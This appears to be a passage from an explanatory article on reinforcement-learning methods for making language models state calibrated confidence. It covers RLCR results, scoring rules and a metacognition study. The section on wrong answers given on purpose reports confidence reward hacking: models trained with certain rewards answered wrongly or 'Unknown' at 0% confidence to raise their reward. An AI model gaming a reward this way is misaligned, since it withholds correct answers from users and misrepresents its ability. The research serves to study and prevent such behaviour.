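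On HotpotQA, the right-or-wrong reward lowered the ECE from 0.53 to 0.37, but only because accuracy rose by 23 points. The published ECE of 0.37, Brier score of 0.37 and AUROC of 0.50 are what a model with this accuracy would get if it wrote 100% after every answer. On the unfamiliar tasks, where accuracy hardly changed, the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. So stated confidence probably rose by about seven points in both settings, although the reward didn't depend on the stated percentage.

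MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, an article from the university where the team works, presents the research as having traced reasoning models' overconfidence to a specific flaw. The results for this model support the narrower conclusion that right-or-wrong rewards made an already very overconfident model slightly more so.

Even the small addition depends on how the researchers asked for a confidence. In another test, they prompted the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to analyze its uncertainty first. Its ECE was 0.39 on the unfamiliar tasks, about the same as the base model's 0.40, and 0.34 on HotpotQA.

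After the training, the model's token probabilities still carried information about which answers were right. On HotpotQA, the average token probability of the answer separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.72, while the model's stated confidence didn't separate them at all. The token probabilities were still far too high, with an ECE of 0.36, because the model had usually settled on an answer during its reasoning.

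### What the Brier penalty taught

With the Brier penalty, accuracy on HotpotQA was almost the same as with the right-or-wrong reward, and ECE fell to 0.03. Writing 62% after every answer would also give an ECE this low, but the Brier score would be worse, at 0.235. The trained model's Brier score was 0.21 and its AUROC was 0.69, so its percentages distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones moderately well. The missing paragraphs may have made this easier, since a model can learn to state a lower percentage when the text it needs isn't there.

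The training format made the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before the percentage. To test whether the analysis or the reward caused the improvement, Damani and colleagues told the trained model to skip the analysis.

| Reward in training | Analysis when tested | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong | No | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong | Yes | 0.34 | 0.39 |
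| With Brier penalty | No | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| With Brier penalty | Yes | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Most of the improvement came from the reward. Skipping the analysis shortened the output on HotpotQA from 249 tokens to 113, with almost no loss of accuracy.

The researchers also compared RLCR with a method that takes more compute. They trained a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B to judge the answers of the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards. This judge had an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the unfamiliar tasks, slightly worse than RLCR on both. Its AUROC on the unfamiliar tasks was 0.58, compared with 0.68 for RLCR. RLCR may do better because a model rating its own answers can use the internal representations that produced them, but the experiments don't test this.

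The pattern was similar when training used 15,000 mathematics problems. On mathematics tests, the base model had an accuracy of 56.1% and an ECE of 0.39. The right-or-wrong reward raised accuracy to 72.9% and lowered the ECE to 0.26, while RLCR raised accuracy to 72.7% and lowered the ECE to 0.10. On unfamiliar tasks, the ECE was 0.45 for the base model, 0.49 after training with the right-or-wrong reward, and 0.25 after RLCR.

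In a further run, the researchers first trained the model to imitate 500 analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. RLCR then lowered the ECE to 0.08 on mathematics and 0.18 on unfamiliar tasks, but accuracy on the unfamiliar tasks fell to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%. The researchers suspect that the imitation step made the model forget some of what it knew.

When the researchers sampled several answers to each question, weighting each vote by its stated confidence selected the right answer more often than a simple majority vote did. But the model trained with the Brier penalty still gave contradictory percentages. Its total confidence in competing answers to a question clustered around 100% on HotpotQA and often exceeded 100% on unfamiliar tasks. An ECE of 0.21 is also large in absolute terms, though less than half of 0.46.

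### Wrong answers given on purpose

Calibration alone is a poor training target. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could answer every question wrongly, state 0% confidence each time, and have a calibration error of zero.

A reward consisting only of the negative Brier score would encourage a model to give answers it knows are wrong and state 0% confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p, the average reward is −p(1 − p). An answer with a 60% chance of being right therefore averages −0.24, while an answer that is certain to be wrong gets 0, the highest possible reward, if the model states 0%. RLCR avoids this problem by adding 1 point for a correct answer, which outweighs the Brier penalty the model could avoid by answering wrongly on purpose.

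If the reward for a correct answer is 1 and the reward subtracts twice the Brier score, an honest attempt with probability p of being correct earns p(2p − 1) on average. A wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns zero, which is more than the honest attempt earns whenever p is below 0.5. At p = 0.4, for example, the honest attempt earns −0.08. If the reward instead subtracts a logarithmic penalty (natural log, not doubled), the wrong answer earns more whenever p is below about 0.65. The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, so being proper isn't enough to make a rule safe to combine with a reward for correctness.

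*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (July 2026) shows that such confidence reward hacking happens in practice. The researchers trained the 3-billion-parameter chat version of Qwen2.5 with different rewards. The table shows the model's accuracy on HotpotQA questions with two paragraphs removed at random, and on the easiest group of DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems.

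| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Right-or-wrong minus Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Right-or-wrong minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Right-or-wrong with logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Negative Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

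When the reward used twice the Brier score, accuracy fell by about a sixth on the easy HotpotQA questions and by more than half on the hard ones. This matches the calculation, since the incentive exists only where the model is likely to be wrong. On some questions, the trained model answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

An incentive doesn't always produce the behavior. On the hard problems of another mathematics set, BigMath, the model was right only about 32% of the time, well below the threshold where giving up brings a higher reward. Yet its accuracy was almost the same with the doubled penalty as with the right-or-wrong reward. The model may never have discovered during training that giving up would increase its reward.

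Even a reward with a theoretical guarantee can fail in training. The researchers prove that certain rewards, including the Brier-log hybrid, favor both honest percentages and the best answers. Yet training with the hybrid reduced accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems to 33.1%. The proof shows which behavior earns the most reward, but a training run may not find that behavior.

### Rewards that lean towards high or low numbers

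Some rewards that favor honesty penalize overstatement more than understatement. For a stated probability q, the Brier-log hybrid gives a reward of q if the answer is right and q + ln(1 − q) if it is wrong, so a wrong answer stated at nearly 100% receives a very large penalty. Another family of rewards penalizes high numbers less. The table gives the average reward, calculated from the published formulas, for an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

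| Reward | States 40% | States 60% | States 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Lenient towards high numbers ("Overconfidence-4") | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Right-or-wrong minus Brier score | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

60% is the best number to state in every row except the right-or-wrong reward, which doesn't depend on the stated number. The other rewards differ in how much is lost by missing 60%. With the Brier penalty, the loss is the same whether the number is 20 points too high or 20 points too low. With the hybrid, the loss is about twice as large when the number is too high. With Overconfidence-4, the loss is larger when the number is too low (0.028 compared with 0.020), though the rounded figures don't show the difference.

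A model that always found the best number would state 60% under all three. Training is imperfect, and the researchers expected its mistakes to fall on the side that is penalized less. They tested this with eight rewards on small Qwen and Gemma models. Stated confidence generally shifted in the predicted direction, from overconfidence towards underconfidence. The exception was Qwen3 4B on DeepMath, where many badly formatted answers distorted the accuracy figures.

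Models trained with the right-or-wrong reward were the most overconfident. In this study the prompt asked for a confidence percentage during training as well, but the reward didn't depend on it, so high percentages weren't directly rewarded. The simplest explanation is that the models already gave high percentages before this training and nothing corrected them. Training could also have raised the percentages by changing the reasoning that comes before them. The published comparison is between rewards, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

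Preference training can leave a model overconfident without rewarding confidence, if it fails to penalize overconfidence. The problem is worse when the model starts out stating only a narrow range of probabilities, because if it almost never states a low number, training has few chances to reward one.

### Knowing the topic or knowing one's own mind

Rewards based on measured correctness work well on questions like those used in training and less well elsewhere, with an ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA and 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, September 2026) examines what a model learns from this kind of training.

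The researchers trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the right option. The questions covered general academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from topics that weren't in the training data. They used direct supervision instead of reinforcement learning and read the prediction from a probe, so the models never learned to write a percentage.

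Before training, the models' written estimates had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the probe's estimates had an average correlation of 0.73. Some of this gain may come from the switch from written numbers to the probe.

Yax and colleagues then compared the predictions with a second quantity, the consistency of the model's answers:

consistency = 1 − H / log M,

where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the M options. It is 1 if all the probability is on one option and 0 if the options are equally likely. Suppose a model gives one of four options 97% and the others 1% each. Its consistency is about 0.88. If the favored option is right, its accuracy is 0.97, and if it's wrong, its accuracy is 0.01. Consistency is the same in both cases, so a model that relies on it can't detect an error that it would make every time.

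On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). The model never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although its real accuracy on many questions was close to zero because it reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, its predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

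The difference seems to depend on how close the test questions are to the training questions. The arithmetic test problems closely resembled the training problems, whereas philosophy and ophthalmology were new topics. After training on arithmetic, models' predictions tracked accuracy on other arithmetic problems but consistency on medical or academic questions. Across individual questions too, predictions tracked accuracy less and consistency more as the distance from the training data grew.

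Yax and colleagues suggest that a model learns to read how concentrated its own answer probabilities are, which it can do for any question. They suggest it also learns how well it usually does on particular kinds of question, much as an outside observer could, and that this knowledge is useful only for similar questions. The ability to track consistency appeared early in training, and the ability to track accuracy came later.

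If the same is true of written percentages, it could explain part of the gap between HotpotQA and the unfamiliar tasks in the RLCR experiment. The evidence is indirect, because Yax and colleagues tested models that answered without reasoning. Consistency is still a useful signal, since a capable model usually repeats right answers more than wrong ones. But a model can also repeat a wrong answer as consistently as a right one, and training on other subjects may never teach it to tell the two apart.

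### Questions with no checkable answer

All the rewards in these experiments require answers to be marked right or wrong. Marking is easy for a date or an equation but much harder for a biography with one false sentence among twenty. Kalai and colleagues note that a text could count as an error if it contains any falsehood, but that it would be more natural to consider how many errors it contains. A single "80%" at the end of the biography would be hard to interpret. Zhang and others (2026), whom the July 2026 study cites, give each sentence its own confidence and reward that confidence with a logarithmic score.

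A human or AI judge then has to assess each sentence, and the model learns to predict the judge's verdict. Suppose a judge accepts every true statement and also a fifth of the false ones. A statement with a 60% chance of being true has a 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 68% chance of being accepted, so the model minimizes its expected Brier penalty by stating 68%. If confident wording makes the judge miss more errors, the best number to state rises further, and a proper scoring rule can't correct this. Kalai and colleagues mention AI judges that sometimes accepted long but incorrect answers, even to mathematics problems. PPO-C has a related weakness because it uses a reward model's score instead of correctness.

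Some requests have no known answer to check a percentage against. If a user asks whether to accept a job offer, nobody will find out how the other choice would have turned out. Developers can only hope that honest percentages on questions with known answers carry over to these requests. The RLCR experiment doesn't test this, because even its unfamiliar tasks had known answers. If a model bases its percentages on how consistent its answers are when a question is far from its training data, a "90%" attached to career advice might mean mainly that the model would give the same advice again.
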